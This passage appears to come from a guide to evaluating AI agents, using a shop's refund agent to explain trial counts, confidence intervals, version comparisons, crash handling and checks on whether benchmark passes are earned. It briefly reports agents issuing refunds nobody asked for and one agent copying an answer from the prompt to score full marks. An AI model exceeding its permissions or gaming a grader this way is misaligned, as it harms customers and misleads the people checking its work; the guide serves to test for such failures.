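- The checker catches every violation. If it misses half of them, 2,995 clean trials leave open a rate of about 0.2%.
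- The tester chooses the number of trials in advance and doesn't repeat the batch until one comes out clean. An agent that breaks a rule in 3% of trials passes a batch of 100 only about 5% of the time, but it has a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten batches.

Trials built from one template often fail the first assumption. Suppose a tester makes 100 refund requests from ten templates by changing names and order numbers. If the agent treats all requests from a template the same way, the 100 trials provide only ten independent results, and the limit is 26% instead of 3%. The correct limit is usually between the two. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors, which make the same correction for average scores by measuring how similar results are within each group. A team looking for rare violations will therefore learn more from 100 different situations than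 from ten situations repeated ten times.

Better tests can also reduce the number of trials needed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures a test by how well it separates a safe system from an unsafe one. Suppose a difficult scenario makes an unsafe agent break a rule 90% of the time and a safe agent 10% of the time. The safe agent is then nine times as likely to complete a trial without a violation. If ordinary requests produce violation rates of 0.1% for the unsafe agent and 0.05% for the safe one, it takes about 4,400 clean trials to get equally strong evidence. These rates are illustrative, and a team would have to establish them for its own scenarios. A scenario in which safe and unsafe agents break the rule equally often provides no evidence of which kind is being tested.

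For the refund agent, such a scenario might involve an angry customer who mentions both orders and asks for "my money back" on one. The violation rate in these trials won't match the rate among ordinary customers, so the shop needs both kinds of test.

### From results to a decision

The shop can combine its results in a fixed order:

1. **Void the trials that the environment spoiled.** Repeat them, and report how many there were. If the agent broke a rule before the fault, keep the violation on record.
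2. **Look for broken rules.** A confirmed violation of a permission or a fixed resource limit blocks the release, whatever the success rate.
3. **Calculate the success rate with an interval.** Compare the interval with a minimum that the shop chose beforehand.

The third step can end without an answer. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. Suppose the shop requires a success rate of at least 85%. If 90 of 100 trials succeed, the 95% interval runs from 82.6% to 94.5%, which includes 85%, so the result is inconclusive. If 180 of 200 succeed, the interval runs from 85.1% to 93.4%, and the agent passes.

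These are Wilson intervals, which work better for small samples than the familiar "rate plus or minus two standard errors". *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that method when there are fewer than a few hundred results. After 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

Repeated trials can be expensive. Bhardwaj calculates that checking 50 scenarios for a 10-point drop takes about 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. Testing a refund costs much less than testing the complex work behind those prices. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each. A sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, reduced the number of trials by 78% in those experiments. The stopping rule must be set before testing starts, because stopping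 whenever the result looks good produces false passes.

### How an average hides a violation

Suppose the shop tests its current agent and a new version on the same 200 requests, once each, and averages three scores:

| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | 180 of 200 (90.0%) | 192 of 200 (96.0%) |
| Within permissions | 200 of 200 (100%) | 197 of 200 (98.5%) |
| At most 12 tool calls | 200 of 200 (100%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |
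| Average score | 96.7% | 98.2% |
| Decision | May stay in use | **Blocked** |

The new version has the better average, but it issued three refunds that nobody had asked for. At that rate, it would issue about 15 unauthorized refunds per 1,000 requests.

The improvement in outcomes is probably real. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, recommends making such comparisons with McNemar's test, which counts only the requests where the two versions differ in outcome. If the new version fixed 18 requests and broke 6, the statistic is (|18 − 6| − 1)² / (18 + 6) = 5.04, giving a *p*-value of about 0.025. The shop should keep the improvement, fix the permission problem and test again.

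The current version's 200 clean trials are consistent with a violation rate of up to 1.5%, the same rate that the new version showed, so the table doesn't prove that the current version is safer. The shop is blocking the new version because it has found a specific fault that it can investigate.

Song requires three to five trials per case for safety and permission rules, and every trial must pass. In Song's constructed example, a prompt change improves the overall score of an agent that reviews customer comments, but the agent also approves three comments containing personal data, so the rule blocks the change. The example has 20 personal-data cases with five trials each. Even if all 100 trials passed, the true violation rate could still be 3% or more.

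Under a strict rule, an agent that meets the target can still fail. An agent that commits a violation in only 0.01% of trials, a tenth of the rate a 0.1% target allows, has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 3,000 trials. Running fewer trials would make such failures less likely, but it would also provide weaker evidence that the agent meets the target.

The shop can put a guard outside the model, such as a refund tool that rejects any order the customer hasn't confirmed. It can then stop a release if any forbidden refund gets through, and track how often the guard blocks the model's attempts.

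*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) also sets a separate threshold for each measure and never averages the scores. A build goes ahead only if it meets every threshold. A build that narrowly misses one is held for human review, and a build that misses seriously, such as by scoring below 70% of the target, is rejected. Human review is reasonable for a success rate of 84% against a target of 85%. It is too lenient for permissions, because an agent that obeyed the rules in 98.5% of trials would count as a narrow miss, and a hurried reviewer might approve it.

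### When the agent may have caused the crash

Discarding trials can bias the results, so the rule for doing it has to be strict. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a trial spoiled by an environment fault count neither for nor against the agent, and that the release wait until a valid trial replaces it. Many trials may need replacing. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) reports 768 scored runs of eight agents, with another 341 set aside because of service failures, cancellations and other infrastructure errors. The researchers chose which runs to count by completion time and status, never by score.

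If a bug in the agent causes errors only on certain inputs, those inputs can get extra attempts, according to *Handling Errors*, a guide to UK AISI's testing software Inspect. The guide recommends comparing repeated trials with the rest. Inspect can also stop a whole batch when errors exceed a chosen share, such as 10%.

The shop should void a trial only if evidence from outside the agent's container shows that the agent didn't cause the fault. Like *InfraBench*, it should score any damage the agent causes, such as crashing the order database with a burst of lookups. *Accelerate Bench* counts running out of memory or time as the agent's failure, which is fair if the reference solution runs comfortably within the same limits.

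When the logs don't show why the database crashed, a developer can replay the agent's tool calls in a fresh environment without the model. If the database crashes again, the calls are the likely cause. If it doesn't, the cause remains uncertain, because the crash may have depended on timing.

Comparing versions can also help. For example, the new and current versions might run the same number of trials on the same machines, with eight crashes for the new version and one for the current version. If both versions were equally likely to crash, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time.

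For the crashes that remain unexplained, the shop can calculate the result both ways. Suppose 180 of 200 scored trials succeeded, and eight more ended in unexplained crashes:

| Treatment of the eight crashes | Success rate | 95% interval | Verdict against an 85% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90.0% | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |
| Count them as failures | 86.5% | 81.2% to 90.5% | Inconclusive |

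Here the release decision depends on the crashes, so the shop has to investigate them or run more trials. If both rows led to the same decision, the cause of the crashes would matter less for the release, though someone should still investigate it.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. In its additional experiments, 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs were scored (99.5%), so the missing runs could hardly change the result. By contrast, Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of trials from one analysis of Terminal-Bench because of infrastructure errors. With that many trials missing, a reader needs to know whether they were concentrated in particular tasks or agents.

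### How many recorded passes hold up?

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, applied several checks to passes that benchmarks had already recorded. Like the shop's procedure, theirs requires every check to succeed and doesn't average them. A pass counts as trusted only if it has four properties:

- **Reproducible grading.** The benchmark's own grader gives a pass again when it runs on the saved output.
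- **Earned result.** The answer comes from the agent's computation or from material it was allowed to use, and the agent didn't invent it or copy it improperly.
- **Honest report.** The agent's claim of completion matches what happened.
- **Stability.** Five runs of the task all end in the same category, such as pass or fail.

The researchers tested five agents on each of two benchmarks:

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
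|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Trusted passes | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |
| 95% interval | 15.0% to 32.6% | 35.2% to 49.5% |
| Passes left after the grading and stability checks alone | 34 | 90 |

The grading and stability checks do not rely on a language model's judgement, and they account for 77% of the rejections on Agents' Last Exam and 87% on Terminal-Bench. Instability was the main problem on Terminal-Bench, where 68 of the 180 passes came from tasks with mixed results.

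One pass on Agents' Last Exam shows why several checks are useful. GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks for a medical task by copying an answer from the prompt that it was supposed to compute. The grader still confirmed the score, and the agent's report matched the result. In five more runs, the agent passed three times and failed twice.

The low percentages show how few passes had full support, but the remaining passes weren't all false. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task would lose 34% of its Terminal-Bench passes to the stability check alone, because the other four runs must also succeed (1 − 0.9⁴). Some passes on Agents' Last Exam also lacked full support because the researchers couldn't rerun the grader.

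The checks can also be too lenient. One "trusted" pass came from an agent that then failed all five repeat runs, because the stability check requires the repeats to agree with each other but not with the original score. Sediqin and colleagues planted correct answers in runs that had passed the "earned result" check. The check then caught 36 of 38 answers that had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 answers that the agent's own code had written out. The stability check also excludes runs in which the agent's environment failed, without establishing whether the agent caused the failure. None of the four checks covers permissions or side effects, so a shop would have to add its own checks for those.

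### What to run, and when

| When | What to run | What to do about a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every code change | Software tests with mock models and recordings, permission tests, and tests of the verifier | Block the change |
| Every night | Reference solutions, and a few live trials of each established task | Repair a broken reference solution, and investigate violations or falling scores |
| Before a release, and after any change to the model, prompt or tool descriptions | The full set of live trials, alternating between the old and new versions | Follow the decision procedure |
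| In use | Rule checks and state checks on every refund, and a weekly sample of transcripts | Stop automatic refunds after a violation |

Block doesn't run live trials when it tests code changes, but Song would run 5% to 15% of the live cases, including every safety case, before merging a change. Safety cases suit these tests because a single violation is worth investigating, whereas a single failed refund may be chance. Song also advises against using a cheaper model for these tests, since models differ in how well they follow instructions.

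The nightly set should contain tasks the agent already does well. Anthropic moves tasks into such a set once their pass rates are high and expects nearly all of them to keep passing. Harder tasks belong in a separate set that measures improvement. When a customer reports a new kind of failure, the team should add a test for it to the nightly set and keep it there after the fix.

A model change counts as a release, even if the provider forces it and the shop hasn't edited any code. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* recommends trying the new version on copies of real requests before the switch. The new version of a refund agent must use a fake payment service during this test, or every customer could be paid twice.

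Monitoring the agent in use can provide thousands of trials, more than a test budget allows, but the results apply only to the conditions in which the agent worked. If a supervisor approves every refund, a clean record shows that the agent and the supervisor together make few mistakes. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that an operator who wants to remove the review needs to know the agent's failure rate without it. The shop should therefore record each refund the agent proposes before the supervisor sees it, and count every forbidden proposal as a violation even if the supervisor stopped it.
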